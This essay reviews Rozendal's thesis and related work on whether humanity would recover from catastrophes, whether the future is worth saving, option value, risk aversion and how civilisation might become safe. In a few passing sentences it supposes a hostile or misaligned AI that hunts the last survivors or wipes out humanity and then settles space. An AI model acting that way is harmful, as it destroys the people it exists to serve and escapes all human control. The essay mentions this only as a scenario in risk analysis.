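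The other poll was about the loss of electricity and industry. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared preparing for such a loss with research on AI safety. Its first model, which relied partly on a poll of people at an effective altruism conference, gave about 88 per cent confidence that the 30 millionth dollar spent on preparation would do more good than the same money spent on AI safety. With one co-author's estimates, the figure was about 50 per cent. This gap suggests that the result depends heavily on whose opinions go into the model.

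### Would the rebuilt world be better or worse?

Rozendal's impression was that most people in the field think this question has no answer. They therefore assume that a rebuilt world would on average be about as good or bad as the present one, with a wide range of possible outcomes.

Rozendal thought a diligent researcher could do better, and gave one example of lower risk and one of higher risk. A rebuilt society might rely less on fossil fuels and so cause less climate change. But it might reinvent weapons of mass destruction, and the period just after their discovery seems much more dangerous than the present.

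To judge whether a rebuilt world would be better or worse than ours, the thesis proposes looking for critical junctures in history. A second attempt might go better if humanity clearly took a wrong turn somewhere, or worse if it clearly took a right turn that it could easily have missed. Rozendal found no obvious turns of either kind. The outcome also depends on whether cultures tend to develop in a particular direction, such as towards more cooperation. If they do, a second history might resemble the first, but otherwise the outcome is very hard to predict, and there may be no recovery at all. Rozendal concluded that people should not expect a rebuilt world to be significantly better or worse.

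However, history may have gone unusually well in some ways. Nick Beckstead, who then worked on global catastrophic risks at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research and charities, discussed several possible examples in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). The past few centuries brought democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and greater equality for women, and Beckstead knew of no other period with comparable progress. A rebuilt world would probably repeat this progress if it tends to follow from science and wealth, but would probably do worse if it was partly luck. Beckstead guessed that historians agree even less about the causes of social progress than about those of the Industrial Revolution.

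Rozendal's neutral view of recovery also fits badly with the thesis's argument that disruption adds randomness to a fairly stable world, and that there are probably more ways for the world to get worse than better. A collapse would add far more randomness, so if the argument holds for disruption, a rebuilt world should also be worse than ours on average.

### Would a smaller catastrophe change humanity's course?

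Even a nuclear war that did not cause collapse would change which countries hold power and how seriously people take the risk of another catastrophe. Rozendal thought these effects get too little attention in models based on individual hazards. If disruption is much more likely than collapse or extinction, and its effects last, much of the value of reducing a hazard may come from preventing disruption or making it less harmful.

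In the thesis, Rozendal applies this idea to people who doubt that the future will be good, for example because they give great weight to suffering. They may not see extinction as a loss for the long-term future, but Rozendal argues that they may still have good reason to reduce the hazards that could cause it. Rozendal excludes AI from the argument because a hostile superintelligence could seek out the last survivors, so it is less clear that AI would be more likely to cause a collapse than extinction.

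Each of the other hazards can lead to disruption, to collapse followed by recovery, or to extinction, either directly or after a collapse. When the same kind of system produces both small and large events, the small ones are usually more common, as with ordinary storms and hurricanes. So disruption should be the most likely result. Rozendal assumed extinction was the least likely, because even a small group of survivors could probably start again.

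The thesis offers two models of how much these probabilities differ. In one, disruption is ten or a hundred times as likely as recovery, which is ten or a hundred times as likely as extinction. In the other, the differences are small. One possible reason is that society is fragile, so a shock either does little damage or causes a collapse. Another is that survivors of a collapse often fail to recover and eventually die out. Rozendal did not know which model was right.

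An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose that a pessimist values the long-term effects of disruption at −1, recovery at 0 and extinction at +10, compared with a future in which the hazard never strikes. If the odds of the three outcomes are 100:10:1, the hazard scores

100 × (−1) + 10 × 0 + 1 × 10 = −90

Preventing it is therefore good, even for the pessimist. If the odds are 3:2:1, the hazard scores

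3 × (−1) + 2 × 0 + 1 × 10 = +7

and this view no longer supports prevention. The scores leave out the deaths and suffering during the catastrophe itself, which are a strong reason to prevent it on almost any moral view.

With these values, the pessimist should favour prevention whenever disruption is more than ten times as likely as extinction. But the −1 is as uncertain as the odds. It assumes that disruption would harm the long-term future a tenth as much as the pessimist thinks extinction would improve it. If the true figure were less than a hundredth, even odds of 100 to 1 would not justify prevention. The argument also applies only to work that makes disruption less likely or less harmful. A refuge that kept a few thousand people alive through the worst disasters would reduce the chance of extinction but do almost nothing about disruption.

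### Is disruption bad on balance?

Rozendal relied largely on Beckstead for the claim that disruption worsens the future. Beckstead was writing about events that kill hundreds of millions of people. His general argument is that nobody fully understands what caused the progress of recent centuries, so nobody can be confident it would survive such a shock. There is very little precedent. The Black Death killed between 17 and 45 per cent of the world's population, but it came before the rapid progress began. The 1918 influenza pandemic and the two world wars each killed about 5 per cent or less.

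Beckstead also described ways the harm could last. Innovative science depends on a fairly small number of places, and on skills learned by working with experts. If a catastrophe hit those places hardest, science might stall for decades or longer. During that time a second catastrophe might strike, or people might use up fossil fuels before finding a replacement. Authoritarian states might gain power over open ones, and advanced technology might later make their rule permanent. Wars might become more common just as weapons became more destructive. Poorer, more violent and less free societies might also handle dangerous inventions less carefully.

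Beckstead thought humanity was significantly more likely than not to recover fully from a catastrophe it survived. But he judged that, leaving AI aside, such catastrophes threaten the long-term future about as much in total as extinction risks do, because they are much more likely.

Disruption might also help, by frightening governments into preparing for something worse or by delaying dangerous technologies until people were more ready for them. Beckstead replied that warnings tend to be specific to one kind of danger. The 1918 pandemic still helps people argue for protection against disease, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Delay would help only if technology slowed more than social progress did, and Beckstead saw no clear reason to expect this. In a comment on the GiveWell post, Sören Mindermann objected that institutions might improve during the extra time. Beckstead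 agreed that this was possible. He had already admitted that the overall judgement would be hard to justify formally.

History provides examples for both sides. Another commenter, Colin Rust, pointed out that historians usually describe the Black Death as good for the peasants who survived it in western Europe, because labour became scarce, wages rose and serfdom declined. Rodriguez cites the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that these gains disappeared within a century. Rust also mentioned the First World War, which killed many scientists and arguably helped cause both the 1918 pandemic and the Second World War.

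Rozendal's example is that the Second World War plausibly contributed to the empowerment of women. The post uses it only to show that disruption can have large social consequences, and doesn't say whether they are usually good or bad. The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence that disruption is good on balance. Women in many countries had won the vote before the war, so the war may have sped up a change that was already happening. The war also produced nuclear weapons, and its effects on women and everyone else might have been very different if the Axis had won.

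The thesis does take a side, and its argument about randomness depends on how good the present is. Random changes will mostly worsen an unusually good situation but may improve a bad one, so Rozendal makes an exception if the world is currently in a particularly bad state. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "less disruption" among the mechanisms that could make early choices persist, and this would apply to bad choices as well as good ones.

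Rozendal's argument is meant for pessimists, but they have the most reason to think humanity is already on a bad course. They can still accept the argument if they believe most alternatives are worse, for instance because a more violent or authoritarian world would create far more suffering. A pessimist who thinks the present course is about as bad as the alternatives has no such reason to fear how a disruption would affect the long-term future.

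## Whether the future is worth saving, and how to make it safe

People who work on extinction risk often assume that the future would be enormously valuable if humanity survived. In the sixth item, Rozendal points out that many people would disagree, and calls the usual arguments for optimism speculative. If the future would contain more suffering than happiness, extinction might be better in the long term, even though it would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

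### Reasons for optimism

Rozendal draws the optimistic arguments mainly from *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* by Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018). They think nearly all future happiness and suffering would occur in scenarios where humanity's descendants settle space, because those scenarios contain the most beings.

They begin by imagining today's world spread across other planets. Most human lives seem worth living, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and there are at least 100 million insects and spiders for every human. Extrapolating from the present doesn't settle much, because their model gives a positive total if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but a negative total if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

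Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue more generally that powerful descendants are very unlikely to want exactly what people today consider bad. They might want what people today would want after long reflection, or things people today consider neutral. Most harm would then be a side effect, as in factory farming, which people developed to get meat, not to hurt animals. A space-settling civilisation might carelessly harm digital minds in the same way, if such minds can feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think efforts to create happiness could plausibly outweigh such side effects, because deliberate effort would produce much more happiness for the same resources. But nobody knows what the lives of neglected digital minds would be like.

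They also argue that others might settle space if humans went extinct. These could be another species that evolves on Earth, aliens, or a misaligned AI that had wiped out humanity. Human values probably depend on human brains and culture, so these others would probably do worse by human standards. This gives pessimists a reason to favour human survival. Optimists may have less reason to favour it, since extinction is a smaller loss if someone else builds a fairly good civilisation.

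### How much suffering counts

The thesis discusses a moral disagreement that would remain even if everyone knew what the future would contain. *Totalism* adds up all welfare and gives happiness and suffering equal weight, while *asymmetric views* give suffering more weight. To show the appeal of asymmetric views, Rozendal imagines a woman whose 75-year life is mostly pleasant but includes several weeks of torture, and asks whether it would have been better not to create her.

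Some asymmetric views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering. Rozendal sets these aside because they always favour extinction, and concentrates on moderate ones. If H is the total welfare of everyone with a good life and S is the total suffering of everyone with a bad one, the value of a future is

N × H − S

where N is 1 for totalism and, in Rozendal's example, 1/10 for a moderate asymmetric view. Both views prefer the future to extinction if H is more than ten times S, and both prefer extinction if H is less than S. Between these limits they disagree. If H is 10 and S is 5, totalism gives +5 and the asymmetric view gives −4.

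One way to settle this is to average the two values, weighted by one's confidence in each view. Someone who finds the views equally plausible gets +0.5. But the asymmetric view can also be written as H − 10 × S, which ranks futures the same way but gives −40 here, lowering the average to −17.5. Whether the future looks good therefore depends on whether the asymmetric view gives happiness less weight or suffering more, and philosophers have no agreed way to decide.

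Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued that totalism outweighs its rivals when populations are very large, because the value it assigns keeps growing with population, while the value many other theories assign levels off. Rozendal replied that the value assigned by moderate asymmetric views also keeps growing. The thesis concludes that the future looks positive to someone who is confident in totalism, comfortable with fragile conclusions and willing to compare moral theories on one scale, but that the future's value is otherwise uncertain.

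### Leaving the decision to later generations

Perhaps nobody needs to decide now. If humanity survives, its descendants can learn more and change course if the future looks bad, whereas nobody can undo extinction. Rozendal breaks down Nick Bostrom's 2013 version of this argument as follows:

1. People are profoundly uncertain about their ultimate aims.
2. If they are, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer the future.
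3. So there is great option value in preserving that ability.
4. Preventing extinction preserves it.

The conclusion is that preventing extinction has great option value.

Rozendal rejects the second premise because an option is worth little unless someone will be able and willing to use it when it matters. To use this one, our descendants would have to notice that the future was going badly, care enough to change it, and be powerful and coordinated enough to succeed. People like that would rarely be in a bad future. The futures that pessimists fear mostly involve people who are powerful but unwise or uncoordinated, and they would not use the option. This also counts against the fourth premise, since survival does not preserve the ability to steer the future wisely if those in power lack it.

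Rozendal considered this passage one of the most valuable parts of the thesis and shared it separately as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. He credited the idea to others, including Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who had roughly estimated the option value at 0.07, using a model in which the value of the future had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9.

The objection still leaves some option value. Lukas Gloor, quoted in a later Forum post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, agrees with the objection but thinks option value still raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". One of his reasons is that our descendants will know more about the world, which could change their view of which risks matter. The most convincing case is probably a well-meaning civilisation that has made a factual mistake. For example, it might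 discover that most wild animals suffer just before taking them to other planets, and it could then change its plans without ending itself. But a civilisation may lose this option as it spreads through space. Anthony DiGiovanni, quoted in the same post, notes that settlers separated by astronomical distances may hardly be able to coordinate.

One commenter on that post did not trust humanity to use such an option well, because many people hold values the commenter found horrifying, such as a belief in harsh retribution. Another objected to the title because the argument is only about preventing extinction. Postponing other irreversible decisions, such as who owns other planets, can still have plenty of option value.

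*Suffering risks*, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A commenter on Rozendal's original post thought they should "loom large" in any estimate of the future's value. The commenter added that preventing extinction might be better even if the future looked negative, because intelligent beings could learn compassion and guard against suffering, which might otherwise evolve again. Rozendal agreed that s-risks were important, even though he had mentioned them only under the seventh item. The commenter's argument has the same problem as the option-value argument, because the worst s-risks come from intelligent beings who lack compassion.

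### Which world gets saved

Estimates of the future's value usually ignore what we can infer about the survivors from their survival. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, points out that if an effort actually prevented a nuclear war, such a war must have been a serious possibility. The people in that world may be unusually violent, which would make their future less promising.

Suppose humans are equally likely to be peaceful or violent by nature. If they are peaceful, there is a 1 per cent chance of a war that ends civilisation, and the future is worth 100 if they avoid it. If they are violent, the chance of war is 50 per cent and the future is worth only 20. Someone who sees that no war has happened should raise the probability that humans are peaceful from 50 to 66 per cent, and should expect the future to be worth about 73. But preventing a war only matters in worlds where one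 would otherwise have happened, and in 98 per cent of those, humans are violent. Preventing a war therefore saves a future worth only about 22 on average.

The numbers are invented, but they show why survival can be a good sign about humanity even though needing a narrow rescue is a bad one. The discount also depends on the hazard. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so deflecting it does not disproportionately save worse worlds.

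Rozendal adds that people who work to prevent extinction also change the world that survives. In a comment, Trammell gave the example of persuading people to care about more kinds of beings. If this persuasion lowers the risk of extinction, it does so by making people kinder, so the worlds it saves are mostly good ones.

### Risk aversion and ignorance

Someone who expects the future to be good on average might still not want to risk a bad one. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, compares a charity that works for a long happy future with one that works for a painless end to humanity. The first charity also makes a long miserable future slightly more likely, because it might make the future long but not happy. Ordinary expected value still favours the first charity on plausible assumptions.

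Pettigrew then uses Lara Buchak's theory of choice, in which risk-averse people give extra weight to worse outcomes. In a simple version, a gamble with a probability p of a good result y and otherwise a bad result x is worth

x + p² × (y − x)

Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has an expected value of 50, but this formula values it at 25, so the birdwatcher should take the 49. Suppose survival brings a 60 per cent chance of a future worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth −100. Survival then has an expected value of +20, but the formula values it at −28, which is worse than extinction at zero.

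Pettigrew also argues that moral decisions should give extra weight to the more risk-averse of the people affected. This argument challenges longtermists, and Pettigrew considers how they might resist it. One weakness is that its basic version counts only pleasure and pain, whereas most moral views forbid killing people who want to live, whatever the totals. Risk aversion also gives people a strong reason to make miserable futures less likely, which does not require anyone to die.

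Kruus, in *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), asks what follows if nobody can tell whether the distant future will be good. Kruus cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political forecasts were little better than chance five years ahead. On the strong version of this view, every good future has an equally likely bad counterpart, so the expected value of the distant future is zero. The main benefit of preventing extinction would then be saving people who are already alive.

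Kruus applied this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on health systems to reduce the risk of extinction from disease by 1 per cent of its current level. The original analysis counted 10¹⁶ future life-years at stake. If only people alive today count, 4 × 10¹¹ life-years are at stake, and the proposal does worse than leading global health charities on five of six estimates. But if the probability of a good future is 50.1 per cent instead of 50, the proposal beats the charities on most estimates.

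This makes the case for preventing extinction look robust, since it requires only slight optimism. But the same arithmetic would make extinction look desirable at 49.9 per cent, and nobody can estimate the distant future that precisely. Poor forecasting does not prove complete ignorance, because Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument about what people want does not depend on predicting particular events. A deeper problem, raised in Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, is that the evidence may support a probability distribution with no expected value, in which case ordinary expected value theory cannot rank any option above another.

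### Survival or a better future

Recent writers have mostly moved from asking whether survival is good to asking whether it should take priority over improving the future. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving multiplied by how well things go for the survivors. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve 20 per cent of what is possible, the future is worth 18 per cent of its maximum. Making survival certain would raise this to 20 per cent, while ensuring that survivors achieve everything possible would raise it to 90 per cent.

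There is more room for improvement in how well things go, but that doesn't mean it is easier to achieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought it was easier to prevent a catastrophe this century than to influence values millions of years from now. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counters that some decisions made this century could become permanent, such as who controls advanced AI, what rights digital minds have and how countries divide up space. If so, people can improve the distant future by influencing or delaying those decisions.

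Forethought argues against Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule would be sound if nearly every future were close to worthless or close to the best possible, but many futures would fall in between if different groups controlled different parts of space and used them well or badly, as they might. In a *Discussion Thread* (2025) on the same choice, Peter Wildeford doubted that the two kinds of work are so separate, because much policy work on catastrophes deals with threats short of extinction.

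### What would make civilisation safe

The seventh uncertainty is how to reach civilisational invulnerability, which is roughly what Ord calls existential security. Even at a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, humanity would last only 100,000 years on average. But if the risk started at 10 per cent and halved every century, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. The huge futures in longtermist calculations therefore depend on reaching something like invulnerability.

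Rozendal refers readers to two of Bostrom's ideas. One is *technological maturity*, the point at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum physically possible. A mature civilisation would have few dangerous inventions left to discover, but it would still have the ones it had already made, so maturity alone would not make it safe.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing serious harm, no world authority can reliably stop states, and people have a wide range of motives. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home, somebody probably would. Bostrom's possible remedies are to restrict technology, change the range of people's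 motives, police individuals much more effectively and strengthen global governance.

Rozendal expected successful strategies to combine technology with legal, cultural and economic change. Vaccines that factories can produce within weeks would protect people even from an attacker who ignores the law, but a treaty might stop a laboratory from creating the disease. Scientists could refuse to publish dangerous methods, and insurers could charge careless laboratories more. Laws and customs can work against dangers that have no technical defence, but they need continued support, and a future government can abandon them. Even perfect control of weapons would not remove the danger Manheim describes, that a system becomes too complex to keep running.

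### When safety makes the future worse

The trade-off that Gertler suggested studying can be written as a simple test. Suppose a safeguard lowers the risk of extinction from p to q, but also lowers the average value of the futures in which humanity survives by a fraction c. It is worth having if

(1 − q) × (1 − c) > 1 − p

Forethought imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but make all later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. The future would be worth 95 per cent of its potential with the government and 99 per cent without it. Bostrom's rule favours the government anyway, because a 5 per cent loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

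Global surveillance is harder to judge. Suppose it would cut extinction risk from 10 to 2 per cent, but with a 5 per cent chance of entrenching a permanent tyranny. If life under the tyranny would have no value overall, surveillance raises the expected value of the future from 90 to 93 per cent of its potential. But if the tyranny would be as bad as a free future would be good, the expected value is 88 per cent, below the 90 per cent expected without surveillance. The case for surveillance depends on how likely and how bad the tyranny would be, and people who give suffering extra weight have more reason to be wary.

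The thesis mentions two reasons why such a regime might last. Advanced surveillance could prevent organised resistance, and rulers who can design new minds might avoid creating rebellious ones. Forethought suggests making major international laws expire unless countries renew them, spreading power over AI among several countries and companies, and temporarily banning claims on resources in space. These measures would help most while nobody is strong enough to ignore them, because an expiry date offers little protection against a government that already watches everyone.

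Many ways to reduce risk involve no such trade-off. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that peace and international cooperation make extinction less likely and tend to improve the future. They add that narrower projects, such as work on particular diseases, get less attention and so may be more promising ways to prevent extinction, but probably do less for cooperation.

Rozendal was unsure whether research on invulnerability would find anything valuable. Ord has since proposed that humanity should first reach existential security and then spend a long time reflecting before it makes irreversible choices. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. Both proposals suggest what to work on, but neither establishes how far the risk would fall or whether it would stay at that level.
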